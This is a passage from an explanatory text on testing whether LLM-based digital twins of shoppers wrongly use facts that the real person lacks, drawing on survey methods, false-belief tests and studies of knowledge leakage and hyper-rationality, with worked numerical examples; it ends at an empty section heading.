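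The wording of a knowledge question can also help keep it from influencing the decision. Bronnenberg and colleagues asked people to pick the active ingredient of each national brand they were familiar with from six options, or to tick "don't know / not sure". The question doesn't mention that the store brand has the same ingredient. The researchers found no survey-related change in how likely households were to buy store brands.

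A "don't know" option reduces guessing and separates ignorance from false belief. Bronnenberg and colleagues count "don't know" as incorrect, which is enough for a score out of five. For a knowledge profile, the tester should record "don't know" and wrong answers separately, because a shopper who has no idea what the store brand contains may choose differently from one who is sure it contains half the dose.

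Some people will guess anyway. If everyone who doesn't know picks one of *m* options at random, and a share *s* of all answers is correct, then the share *k* who really know is

$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

With four options and 50 percent correct, this gives (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, so only about 33 percent know the answer. When there is a "don't know" option, the correction should use only the wrong answers, because people who tick "don't know" aren't guessing:

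$$k = \text{share right} - \frac{\text{share wrong}}{m-1}$$

If 50 percent of answers are right, 20 percent are wrong and 30 percent are "don't know", the estimate is 50 − 20/3, or about 43 percent. The average respondent in the ingredient survey answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. The corrected figure lies between 51 and 59 percent, depending on how many of the remaining answers were "don't know". Both formulas assume that people who guess are equally likely to pick any option, which fails if one wrong option sounds much more familiar than the others.

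The correction works for a group but doesn't identify which people guessed correctly. In the example with 50 percent correct, a third of the people with a correct answer guessed it. If the tester adds a second question about the same fact and counts only people who get both right, the share of guessers among them falls to about 11 percent, if the guesses are independent. Wrong answers are more reliable, since few people who know a fact will miss an easy question about it. This helps the tester because divergent cases come from people who lack the fact.

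Some people claim to know things they don't, and psychologists detect this by asking about things that do not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire in which respondents rate 150 names, events, products and other items from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Thirty of the items are invented, and any claim to know one of them counts as an overclaim.

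The simplest correction subtracts the share of invented items a person claims from the share of real ones. Suppose two shoppers each claim to know 80 percent of the real items, but one claims 10 percent of the invented items and the other 60 percent. Their corrected scores are 70 and 20. Paulhus and colleagues prefer signal detection analysis, a method for measuring how well someone distinguishes real signals from noise. It produces one score for knowledge and another for the general tendency to say yes. A common version of the knowledge score is

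$$d' = z(\text{share of real items claimed}) - z(\text{share of invented items claimed})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first shopper scores 2.1 and the second 0.6.

Two results make the technique practical for testing twins. In a small preliminary study of 44 students, those who overclaimed in one subject area tended to do so in others, and their scores were fairly stable over eight weeks. A tester can therefore measure overclaiming with questions on poetry or history, without mentioning painkillers. In later studies, the overclaiming score remained valid even when the researchers warned people that some items were invented. But the score describes a general habit, so the tester still needs to ask a direct question to find out whether Dana knows about the ingredient.

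### Telling some people the fact, or asking everyone twice

To find the divergent cases, the tester also needs to know how knowing the fact would change people's choices. The tester can tell a random half of the participants the fact and compare their choices with those of the other half. Because the split is random, the two groups should differ only in what they know. For example, if 30 of 100 uninformed shoppers and 70 of 100 informed shoppers pick the store brand, the average effect is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.5.

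This average does not show who would switch. Of every 100 people, 40 may switch to the store brand and none to the branded box. The totals would be the same if all 70 people who prefer the branded box when uninformed switched to the store brand and the other 30 switched to the branded box. The share of divergent cases could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

An assumption about how the fact affects people can narrow this range. Learning that two tablets have the same ingredient should hardly ever make someone like the store brand less. If it never does, exactly 40 of the 70 uninformed people who picked the branded box would switch after learning it. Each of the 70 then has a 57 percent chance of being a divergent case, and the tester still can't tell whether Dana is one.

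Alternatively, the tester can let Dana choose, tell her about the ingredient, and let her choose again. This produces both choices for the same person, so the tester can identify divergent cases directly. But Dana may stick to her first choice to seem consistent, which hides some divergent cases. She may also switch to be helpful because she guesses that the tester wants the new information to change her mind, which creates false ones. The tester can't cancel these effects by reversing the order for half the participants, because people can't unlearn the fact.

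People also change their answers for no apparent reason, as participants did in 15 percent of the repeated product choices that Deng and colleagues used. A tester who attributed every change to the fact would find divergent cases even if the fact were irrelevant.

| | One choice per person, half told the fact | Two choices per person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the fact | Clean | Mixed with consistency, demand and chance |
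| Both choices of one individual | No | Yes |
| People needed | More | Fewer |
| Main safeguard | Random assignment | A comparison group that receives an irrelevant fact |

The two designs work well together. Everyone chooses once, then a random half read about the ingredient while the others read something irrelevant about the packaging, and everyone chooses again. If 45 of 100 people change their choice after the relevant fact and 15 of 100 after the irrelevant one, roughly 15 of the 45 changes would probably have happened without the relevant fact. A delay between the two choices, real money at stake and several unrelated facts in the reading make it harder for participants to guess what the experimenter expects.

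The tester must also keep Dana's first choice out of the twin's prompt, because otherwise the twin could mostly repeat it, as with any near-duplicate. Pohl and colleagues asked six models to predict people's stances after they had read Reddit comments. Given a person's actual initial stance, five of the six showed no systematic bias in one direction. But all six failed to simulate the initial stances, and when they started from their own simulated stances, they also failed to reproduce how people changed their views.

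### When the person knows more than the base model

A complete test also includes facts that the person has and the base model lacks, which makes four combinations.

| | Base model has the fact | Base model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the fact | Both can use it | The twin may miss the person's reason |
| Person lacks the fact | Divergent if the fact would reverse the choice | Neither can use it, so this is a control |

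The top right case should be counted separately because it is usually not a divergent case. When Dana avoids the store brand because it once made her ill, her actual and informed choices are both the branded box. A tester who looked only at divergent cases would never notice that the twin predicts her choice incorrectly.

The tester can create a fact that is true but appears in no training text. Suppose participants choose between a blue ticket marked "3 dollars" and a red one marked "4 dollars", and the tester has decided that blue tickets pay double this week. The tester tells a random half of the participants. They should take the blue ticket for 6 dollars, and the rest, who are the control group, should take the red one. A twin that hasn't been given the fact will predict red for everyone and be wrong about the informed half. The stakes are real, nobody has to be deceived, and the tester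 knows exactly who has the fact.

Private experiences are closer to what a real proxy would miss, but they are harder to test, since a tester can't remove Dana's memory of her illness to see what she would buy without it. The tester can instead ask participants after each choice whether anything from their own experience affected it, then search the twin's data for the experience they report. If it is missing, the case belongs in the top right of the table. This method depends on people knowing and reporting their own reasons, so invented facts give cleaner evidence.

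A tester can also check whether the twin makes up the missing experience. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, checks this in the simulated clients who consult them. Two legal experts wrote a question about a specific fact in each of 72 cases. They asked it once while the simulator had the fact, and again after removing the fact and anything from which the simulator could infer it. After the removal, a good simulated client admits that it doesn't know. For Dana, the tester would delete every trace of the illness from the twin's prompt and ask whether a painkiller has ever disagreed with her. The twin is guessing if it confidently describes an upset stomach or denies ever having had one.

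### Lessons from false-belief tests

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how children understand other minds by using decisions that depend on what someone doesn't know. In the false-belief test, a character sees an object put into one container and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the object to another container. Children who say she will look in the new container are answering from their own knowledge rather than hers. The test's design makes it a divergent case, because the character would look in the new container if she knew about the move.

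Early results for language models showed that a test of whether a twin accounts for what a person knows needs a matched control. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman then made small changes that removed the false belief. In one original task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she were mistaken. Similarly, if a test of twins included only people who don't know the relevant fact, a twin that assumes everyone is uninformed would get every case right. The test should also include people who know the fact and face the same choice.

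In Ackerman's test, a model plays a text game in which characters watch objects move between containers and enter or leave the room. It must then decide whether to pay to tell a teammate something, pay to ask, or do nothing. Each condition is balanced, so always giving the same one of the two plausible responses is right only half the time. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models, also without written reasoning, matched the human participants at judging what others know, but not at recognising when they themselves lacked information. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect at both. The human baseline was only ten people recruited from AI-related online groups, so it shows mainly that the tasks are clear.

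A model can recognise that a character lacks a fact and still wrongly predict what she will do. In the stories by Gu and colleagues, leading models were over 95 percent accurate when asked whether the person was aware of the hidden fact. Even large models such as GPT-4o and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5 did at least 30 percent worse when asked what she would do next. One reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 84 percent on that question. Newer models may well do better, but the gap is a good reason to score a twin on its choice. A twin that correctly reports that Dana doesn't know about the ingredient might still buy the store brand for her.

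The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 openly available models with people on the same task. Both were more likely to name the original location when the character had a false belief, but the shift was considerably larger in people. Twins that respond too weakly to ignorance would get some divergent cases right but still overestimate sales of the store brand.

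### Giving each side only its own information

Step 5 requires the twin to see what the person saw, including the same wording, prices and order of options. This is harder when a decision involves other people who know different things, such as a seller who knows a used car's faults. According to *Doing Things with Words* (2025), many tests give the model "omniscient knowledge" by showing it the whole conversation, which mixes up the model's information with the character's.

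Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much a simulation can change when one model has both characters' private information. In one version, a single model was given both characters' private goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In another, two copies of the model each played one character and were given only that character's information. The researchers ran 450 simulations per model and setting, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now old models.

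When the characters bargained over a purchase, the single model that saw everything reached a deal in 94 percent of conversations, compared with 30 percent for the separate agents. In another task, two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The single model first mentioned the friend's name 13 percent of the way into the conversation on average, compared with 39 percent for the separate agents, because it used one character's private list to write the other character's lines. To test whether access to information explained these differences, the researchers also let separate agents read each other's secrets. These agents did about as well as the single model in the friend task but still much worse in bargaining, so part of the difference in deals comes from having one model write both sides.

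GPT-3.5 picked up the faults of the unrealistic conversations when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. Separate agents using the fine-tuned model reached a deal in 93 percent of bargaining conversations, but they barely improved at finding a mutual friend, because they could no longer read the answer off the other person's list. The researchers recommend that every simulation study report what each agent can see. They had to read the program code of one well-known earlier study to find this out.

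Later studies keep each agent's information separate but still have problems. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to simulate markets in which expert sellers know more than their customers about what the customers need. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an experiment by Kremer and Debo in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that involves a wait. Some know its quality, and the others have to infer it partly from what earlier consumers did. No model reproduced all the original results, and in one condition a model's uninformed consumers almost never bought. The paper points out that an uninformed agent may fail only because the simulated agents before it behaved unrealistically and gave it no useful information. A tester assessing one person's twin can avoid this by showing it the choices real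 people made before that person's turn.

Separate prompts keep facts such as a seller's lowest acceptable price private, but public facts such as the painkiller's ingredient remain in the base model.

### Scoring the divergent cases

Suppose 200 people choose between the two boxes and later take the knowledge test. Those who don't know the fact then read it and choose again. For simplicity, assume the tester has already allowed for people who would have changed their choice without reading the fact. The tester compares the twins' choices with the people's first choices.

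| Person's choices | People | Twins correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store brand, with or without the fact | 96 | 87 | 91% |
| Branded box, with or without the fact | 34 | 27 | 79% |
| Branded box at first, store brand once informed | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 135 | 67.5% |

The divergent cases are in the third row, with a 95 percent interval of 21 to 42 percent. On its own, this low score could mean either that the twins use the fact or that they rarely predict the branded box for anyone. The second row helps to distinguish these explanations because it contains people who made the same choice as those in the third row but would not change it, for instance because they enjoy the familiar packaging. The twins are right about 79 percent of them, so they can recognise many people who want the brand. If they had been right about only 30 percent of this group too, a general bias against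 branded boxes would have explained the result just as well.

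## Checking whether the twin uses facts the person lacks

An early sign that language models put their own knowledge into the people they simulate came from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), in which Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models answer factual questions in the roles of many different people. When real people estimate a quantity they have never looked up, their guesses vary widely, and the average is often good only because the errors cancel out. Some simulated crowds, including those played by ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave implausibly exact individual answers, which the paper calls *hyper-accuracy distortion*. Twins built from real people's data can have the same fault. For example, nearly all the Twin-2K-500 twins gave the exact number of African countries in the United Nations.

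Ratings and purchases, unlike a quiz, have no right answers to count. Lee and colleagues point out that asking Dana's twin whether Dana knows about the ingredient is circular, because the model that may be using the fact also produces the answer.

### Rating a real item and an invented one

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a test that avoids both problems. They collected obscure but real items from six fields: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations. For each item, they looked up a documented fact that counts for or against it. They then invented names that are spelled like the real one and seem to belong to the same category, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the supplement psyllium husk.

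An invented name is useful only if the models have no information about it. The researchers therefore asked every model in the study whether it recognized each of the 1,158 candidates, and discarded the 697 for which at least one model answered yes. They also dropped 14 real items that had no look-alikes left, leaving 178 pairs, 88 with a favorable real item and 90 with an unfavorable one.

The models then played invented people who would know little about the field, with three such profiles per field. In the main condition, the prompt also stated that the person had never heard of the specific item. The model rated the real item and its look-alike in separate questions on the same scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other:

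$$d = \text{rating of the real item} - \text{rating of its look-alike}$$

Both ratings reflect the persona's general tendency to rate things high or low, the impression the name makes, and expectations about the type of item, such as a supplement. Only the rating of the real item can also reflect facts the base model learned in training. If those facts had no effect on the rating, and the look-alike were a fair match, *d* should be zero on average. Both questions also require the same reasoning, so a model that reasons better than the persona should not produce a difference for that reason alone.

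The full experiment produced 145,560 ratings from five model endpoints, or versions that customers access over the internet. Two were for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and three were for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For comparison, some ratings came from expert personas or from models without a persona.

In the main condition, the models rated favorable real items 0.324 points higher than their look-alikes, with a 95 percent interval of 0.243 to 0.407. The real item scored higher in 72 of the 88 pairs, and the average difference was still 0.229 points after the researchers removed the ten largest differences, so a few unusual items do not explain the effect. All five models showed it, from 0.188 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

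A third of a point is small by comparison with the models' ratings when they played experts who could use their knowledge. In that role, they rated favorable items at least 2.8 points above unfavorable ones. Telling the models to be ignorant therefore seems to remove most of the effect of the facts. But the remaining effect is mostly in one direction, so a company can't average it away by simulating more people.

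### What the model says the persona knows

In a separate check, Lee and colleagues told two of the models that the persona had never heard of an item, then asked whether the persona knew it. Each model answered 96 questions, covering 24 real items with two profiles per item and two repetitions. Neither model ever answered that the persona knew a real item. Yet in the rating experiment, with the same kind of instruction, these two models rated favorable real items 0.289 and 0.407 points higher than the look-alikes.

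A tester who relied on the direct question would conclude that the instruction had worked perfectly. But a model's correct statement about what someone knew poorly predicted how the model then made that person behave, as in the short stories that Gu and colleagues used.

The direct question still helps find more obvious failures. When the prompt described an uninformed person but did not mention the item, the simulated people claimed to know 14.3 percent of the favorable real items, 4.9 percent of the unfavorable ones, and none of the look-alikes. A general description such as "has little interest in nutrition" therefore doesn't ensure that a simulated person is ignorant of a particular supplement.

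Lee and colleagues also calculated the difference using only ratings where the model said that the persona did not know the item. For favorable items, it was 0.391 points when the model answered the knowledge question before rating and 0.467 when it answered afterwards. Both are larger than the 0.324 from the main condition, but the intervals overlap, so this comparison doesn't establish that stating outright that the persona doesn't know the item works better.

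### Opposite effects that cancel out

If facts leak into ratings, items with a bad record should score lower than their look-alikes. For the 90 unfavorable items together, the difference was +0.077, with an interval from −0.057 to 0.204. The results for individual fields look quite different from this combined result, which on its own would suggest that the models kept unfavorable facts out of their answers.

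| Field | Favorable items | Unfavorable items |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 |
| Civic organizations | +0.052 | +0.244 |

Lee and colleagues relate this pattern to what the model was asked to rate. For household chemicals, it rated how safe the product is to use around the home, which directly concerns a documented hazard. For brands, it rated how likely the person would be to buy from the company, and a real company with a bad record still scored higher than a made-up company name.

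The two fields with the most direct questions, household chemicals and food additives, have an average difference of −0.359. Brands and civic organizations, with the least direct questions, have an average of +0.438. Each of these groups contains 32 unfavorable items, and the published figures imply that the other 26 average about +0.17. The overall result is then

$$\frac{32(-0.359) + 32(0.438) + 26(0.17)}{90} \approx 0.077$$

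The overall figure is close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Testers checking for leakage should therefore report the difference for each type of question. The same cancellation could happen if a company validates simulated answers against a human survey by comparing only averages over the whole questionnaire.

The explanation based on question wording is less certain than the differences themselves, because the researchers grouped the fields this way after seeing the overall result. Each field also had its own items and question, so the reversal could come from the subject matter. The same signs appear in the two conditions where the model had to say whether the persona knew the item, but those conditions used the same items and questions, so they can't rule out subject matter as the cause. A better test would ask about both safety and willingness to buy for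 the same chemical.

### Familiarity and content

A base model has at least two kinds of information about a real item. It may recognize the name, which can make the item seem established, and it may know what sources report about the item. Recognition should raise the ratings of favorable and unfavorable items alike. Content should raise the ratings of favorable items and lower those of unfavorable ones. If *F* is the effect of familiarity and *S* the effect of content, then

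$$d_{\text{fav}} = F + S \qquad d_{\text{unfav}} = F - S$$

Solving for the two effects gives

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{fav}} + d_{\text{unfav}}}{2} \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{fav}} - d_{\text{unfav}}}{2}$$

For brands, *F* is (0.505 + 0.631)/2 = 0.568 and *S* is (0.505 − 0.631)/2 = −0.063. The models seem to have favored companies they recognized, largely regardless of the companies' records. For household chemicals, *S* is 0.425, so content matters most, but *F* is −0.140. There is no obvious reason why recognizing a chemical would make it seem less safe, so the negative value may be noise, or the calculation may not fit this field.

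The calculation assumes that familiarity adds the same amount to both kinds of items, that good and bad facts are equally powerful, and that the effects of familiarity and facts add together. Suppose familiarity adds 0.3 points to every item, a good fact adds 0.1 and a bad fact subtracts 0.6. The differences are then +0.4 and −0.3, which gives an *F* of 0.05 and an *S* of 0.35. A tester would wrongly conclude that familiarity hardly matters. This is a realistic concern because bad news often affects people more than good news. The negative difference for unfavorable household chemicals doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it comes directly from the ratings.

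If familiarity has a similar effect in digital twins, it could mislead a company about to launch a product. Suppose shoppers have heard of neither the new product nor an obscure older competitor. The base model's training data includes text about the competitor but not about the new product, so the twins may favor the competitor because of a familiarity that the shoppers don't have.

### Limits of the evidence

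The researchers wrote all the profiles themselves, and none represents a real person. Their result is therefore about simulated respondents in general and does not measure how often leakage makes a digital twin mispredict the person it models.

They also had no human ratings for comparison. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still rate it higher than "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" is an ordinary word that suggests something natural. If people who don't know the items also show a difference of 0.2 points, a twin should show the same difference, and only about 0.12 of the 0.324 points would be an error. If people show no difference, the full 0.324 points is an error. Lee and colleagues therefore do not claim to know which way the effect would bias a survey.

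The real and invented names were not perfectly matched either. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the number of tokens in a name helps to predict whether it is real. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the target was below 0.60, but token counts scored 0.602 for OpenAI's models and 0.646 for Google's. These scores are for the whole collection of names, so the 178 selected pairs may be matched better or worse.

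Even the invented names hint at whether an item is favorable. Without any persona, the models rated look-alikes of favorable items 0.791 points higher than look-alikes of unfavorable ones. Subtracting the look-alike's rating removes the effect of hints that both names share, but not of hints that appear only in the real name.

The screening may also have missed some names the models knew. It used the same models as the experiment and removed any name that a model reported recognizing, but the study found that a model's answers about knowledge can differ from its ratings. Each real item also had only one look-alike, so an invented name that happens to sound unpleasant would distort that pair's result.

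All five authors work for the company Dalpha and report no other funding or competing interests. They tested models from only two developers, so the size of the effect may differ in open models and other companies' models.

### Running the test with real people

To use this test on digital twins, a researcher would need people who have really never heard of some of the items. They could rate the real items and the look-alikes first and answer recognition questions afterwards. The look-alikes would then also help to catch people who claim to know things they don't. Each person's twin would receive their data and a record of which items they don't know, and would rate the same names. Leakage is the twins' difference minus the people's difference:

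$$L = (T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{invented}}) - (H_{\text{real}} - H_{\text{invented}})$$

Here *T* stands for the twins' average rating and *H* for the people's. For example, suppose the twins rate the real items at 4.0 and the look-alikes at 3.6, while the people rate them at 3.5 and 3.3. The twins' difference is 0.4 and the people's is 0.2, so the leakage is 0.2 points. The twins also rate both kinds of items too high, but that shared error cancels out because it isn't caused by knowledge of the real items.

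Such a study would need many ratings. If each of the four ratings varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, *L* has a standard deviation of 2 points for one person and one pair of items. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 combinations of a person and an item pair, and more if results for the same item or person tend to be similar. The estimate for one person would usually be too uncertain to use, so the test is better for measuring how much a method of building twins leaks than for certifying a particular twin.

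The study should also include people who know the items. Their twins should rate well-known good items higher and bad ones lower, as the people do. If the twins show the same difference whether or not their person knows an item, their ratings do not depend on the record of what the person knows. Using several look-alikes per item and screening them with models that the researcher does not test would address two of the weaknesses in the original study. Real purchases would show whether a shift in ratings is large enough to change what a twin buys.

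Dana's case needs a further change, because she has heard of both painkillers and lacks only a fact about them. A tester could ask her twin to choose between the real boxes, and also between an invented brand and an invented store brand at the same prices. If the twin picks the store brand in the real pair but the branded box in the invented pair, it is probably using facts about the real products.

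If the twin takes the store brand both times, the result is ambiguous. The twin may be applying the general rule that store-brand medicines usually contain the same ingredient as the brand-name version. Dana may not know this rule either, but the comparison can't detect the twin's use of it because the rule also applies to the invented pair.

### Abilities the person does not have

A model can also be too capable for the person it plays. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "capability intrusion" and gives the example of a model that plays an elementary school student and spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra. To avoid this, the model needs to suppress a skill, and a stronger model will not necessarily be better at that. The paper raises the problem only in its discussion and does not report how often it occurs.

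Their benchmark measures whether a persona's traits guide a model's behavior when the task does not mention them. It contains 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, each embedded in a long invented profile. In one task, a vegan persona orders a meal, and a program checks whether the final order is entirely plant-based. Some coding tasks come closer to testing for capability intrusion. In one, a persona who habitually writes no error handling has to write a program that reads temperature records, some of them malformed, and a checker counts the error-handling blocks. But this tests a habit rather than a gap in knowledge, since the developer in the profile may well know how to handle errors.

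The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7 percent of all tasks. This is encouraging for simulating people's tastes and habits, but it is little evidence that the model can simulate someone who knows less than it does. The benchmark also has no human comparison, because its personas are synthetic.

The study by Huang and colleagues adds evidence that answers to questions can differ from actions. In each of 140 scenarios, they gave six models the same persona and errand as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 of the questionnaires but failed 37 of those 120 scenarios in the desktop program. The stronger GPT-6 Astra passed 119 questionnaires and failed 17 of those scenarios in the desktop program. Some of these failures may come from clicking in the wrong place or from chance, since the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time.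 Still, a tester who wants to know what a twin will buy should have it go through the purchase.

### Hyper-rationality in digital twins

The hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found in twins of real people includes both more skill and more knowledge than those people have. In one of their 19 studies, twins answered factual questions about fees and surcharges much more accurately than people did. Each twin's prompt included its person's answers to 85 questions from cognitive tests, many of which reveal mistakes, but the twins still knew more than was realistic.

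The twins also supported government regulation of fees more than people did. Peng and colleagues classify this as an ideological bias, and they may be right. But someone who knows more about surcharges might also want more regulation, so the twins' extra knowledge could have contributed. Telling some participants the facts and then asking them about regulation again would help distinguish the two explanations.

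Other results concern how the twins reason. They chose answers associated with good intuition about numbers more often than people did, and they were more likely to choose online content to influence what a platform would recommend to them later. People in the study showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, but the twins did not. For example, some shoppers may become more likely to buy a 9-dollar box of painkillers if the shelf also holds an otherwise identical box at 10 dollars. Neither the twins nor the people showed a compromise effect, which is a preference for the middle option.

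Knowing facts that the person lacks can even make a twin look less rational. People often stay with the option that applies if they do nothing, which researchers call a default effect. In a scenario about green energy, people showed this effect but the twins did not. In a famous scenario about organ donation, the twins showed a strong effect and the people showed none. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins drew on published results in the base model's training data.

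A study of misinformation had a similar outcome. Earlier research suggested that reminding people to consider accuracy makes them less willing to share false headlines relative to true ones. The reminder had this effect on the twins but no reliable effect on the people they represented. The extra knowledge here is the earlier finding, which few participants would have read about. A humanlike bias therefore doesn't prove that a twin is using only what the person knows.

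### Separating excess knowledge from excess reasoning

A twin that knows more than the person can make the same choice as one that reasons better than the person, but a tester can tell them apart by changing which facts the question includes. Suppose shoppers want the lowest cost per dose and are choosing between two well-known painkillers. One box holds 16 tablets for $4.00 and the other holds 24 for $4.20. The second looks cheaper, at 17.5 cents per tablet instead of 25. But its tablets are half as strong, so a full dose takes two tablets and costs 35 cents.

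To choose the first box for this reason, a shopper has to know the strengths and do the calculation. The tester can show one group only the prices and the number of tablets, a second group the strengths as well, and a third group all of that plus the cost per dose. The results might look like this.

| What the question states | People who pick the first box | Twins who pick it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
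| Prices and number of tablets | 20% | 90% | 70 |
| Also the strength of the tablets | 60% | 94% | 34 |
| Also the cost per dose | 90% | 95% | 5 |

In this invented example, stating the strengths reduces the gap by 36 points, which suggests the twins were using a fact people lacked. Giving the cost per dose reduces it by another 29 points, which suggests the twins were also better at the calculation. Neither change explains the remaining 5 points. The method is imperfect because printing the strengths also signals to people that strength matters, and some of them may have known the strengths without thinking of them.

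If a question states every relevant fact, the twin's extra knowledge of the facts can't explain the gap between its answer and the person's. The vaccine question in Twin-2K-500, for example, gave both risks. The five economic games in the study by Park and colleagues also stated the rules under which participants decided how much money to keep, share or contribute.

Park and colleagues measured hyper-rationality by how much closer the simulations' average choice was to the one that maximizes a player's own earnings than to what people actually did. Using interviews and survey answers left this measure practically unchanged and made the simulations no better at distinguishing individuals. Across people, the correlation between simulated and actual choices was 0.56 with demographic data, but between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews, surveys or both. When participants repeated the choices two weeks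 later, their two sets of choices correlated at 0.90.

Fine-tuning on other participants' choices did not reduce the distortion either, although the estimate is very uncertain. After fine-tuning, the model contributed more than people do, instead of less.

Excess reasoning skill does not convincingly explain all of these results. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The first player earns the most by keeping everything, which takes no skill to see. A simulation that keeps too much probably underestimates how much the person cares about the other player, which is an error about values. This kind of error also explains the excessive contributions after fine-tuning better than a change in reasoning ability does.

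Park and colleagues likewise suspect that interviews capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They suggest asking people hypothetical questions about dividing money between themselves and others, which might improve predictions of who is generous even when nobody will find out.

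## Giving the twin the person's knowledge and finding the cause of its errors

To fix a twin that picks the wrong painkiller, a developer has to find out whether it used a fact Dana doesn't know or misjudged what she wants. The twin's statements about what Dana knows are unreliable, so it is better to run it three times on the same decision and change only the information in its prompt about what she knows.

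The first run uses Dana's attitudes and background. The second adds her knowledge profile, which the tester measured separately. The third replaces her profile with that of a shopper who knows about the ingredient. If the twin switches to the branded box in the second run and returns to the store brand in the third, the fact about the ingredient that Dana doesn't know probably caused the error. These invented results show the comparison for 200 shoppers, half of whom know the fact.

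| Data in the prompt | Correct for 100 people who lack the fact and buy the brand | Correct for 100 people who know it and buy the store brand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes only | 30 | 90 | 60% |
| Attitudes and own knowledge profile | 75 | 88 | 81.5% |
| Attitudes and the profile of someone with the opposite knowledge | 28 | 35 | 31.5% |

The right profile removes 45 of the 70 errors about people who lack the fact. The other 25 must have a different cause, such as a mistake about the person's values, the twin reasoning better than the person, a private experience missing from the prompt, or chance. The third row shows that the content of the profile matters. If the wrong profile had also produced 75 correct answers in the first column, the twins might have become more cautious simply because their prompts discussed knowledge.

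Giving a twin more personal data does not always make it more accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that Twin-2K-500 twins had an accuracy of 0.765 with demographic data alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A few profile variables also predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the people's. Twins might rely too heavily on a knowledge profile in the same way. For example, every twin marked as unaware might buy the brand, including twins of thrifty shoppers who would take the cheaper box anyway.

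The wrong profile takes some care to construct. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for simulated users whose prompts include notes on when they may reveal each private matter. A placebo must keep the form of these notes and change only their information. Swapping the notes between users left 66.3 percent of items with their true condition, and one way of swapping them within a user produced impossible combinations for 64.8 percent.

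Knowledge profiles overlap too. If 80 percent of shoppers know a fact, then 68 percent of the time two randomly chosen shoppers will either both know it or both not know it. The tester should pick a donor who differs from the person on the fact that matters but knows a similar number of facts overall, and check that the combination is believable.

### When values and knowledge interact

The three runs can lead to the wrong diagnosis if the twin has two faults. In the original example, relief is worth 20 dollars to Dana, and she gives the store brand a 50 percent chance of working. Suppose her twin values relief at 12 dollars and also uses the fact about the ingredient. The branded box has a 90 percent chance of working in every row.

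| Value of relief | Store brand's chance of working | Branded box | Store brand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 dollars (wrong) | 90% (wrong) | 1.80 | 7.80 | Store brand |
| 12 dollars (wrong) | 50% (Dana's) | 1.80 | 3.00 | Store brand |
| 20 dollars (Dana's) | 90% (wrong) | 9.00 | 15.00 | Store brand |
| 20 dollars (Dana's) | 50% (Dana's) | 9.00 | 7.00 | Branded |

Adding the right knowledge profile moves the twin from the first row to the second, but it still buys the store brand, and a tester would conclude that knowledge was not the problem. Correcting only the values doesn't change the choice either, so a tester who tried each correction separately would reject both.

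Two faults in a twin can also cancel out. Dana's neighbor does not know about the ingredient, but relief is worth only 12 dollars to him, so he buys the store brand. A twin that values his relief at 20 dollars and uses the ingredient fact he lacks also predicts the store brand. Adding his true profile fixes the second fault but leaves the first, so the twin now wrongly predicts that he buys the branded box.

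To separate the faults, the tester can ask Dana and her twin a version of the question that states each tablet's chance of working, so that neither needs to know those chances already. Dana's answers to several such questions provide better data on her values. The tester can then run the twin with and without those answers in the prompt, and with and without the knowledge profile, which makes four combinations. Each combination needs repeated runs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and one corrected choice may be luck.

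Even after a twin's choice has been corrected to match the person's, it may rest on a belief the person doesn't hold. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) concerns students who make the same mistake through different reasoning. Shoppers can also make the same choice for different reasons. One buys the name brand because she vaguely distrusts the store brand, and another because she believes each store-brand tablet contains half the dose. Offering a store-brand box with twice as many tablets for 5 dollars could distinguish them, since the extra tablets would make up for the supposed lower dose but wouldn't address the distrust.

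A developer should also test each addition to the profile on held-out decisions, because even a true description can make a simulation less accurate, as Na and colleagues found with their games.

### Instructions and lists of facts

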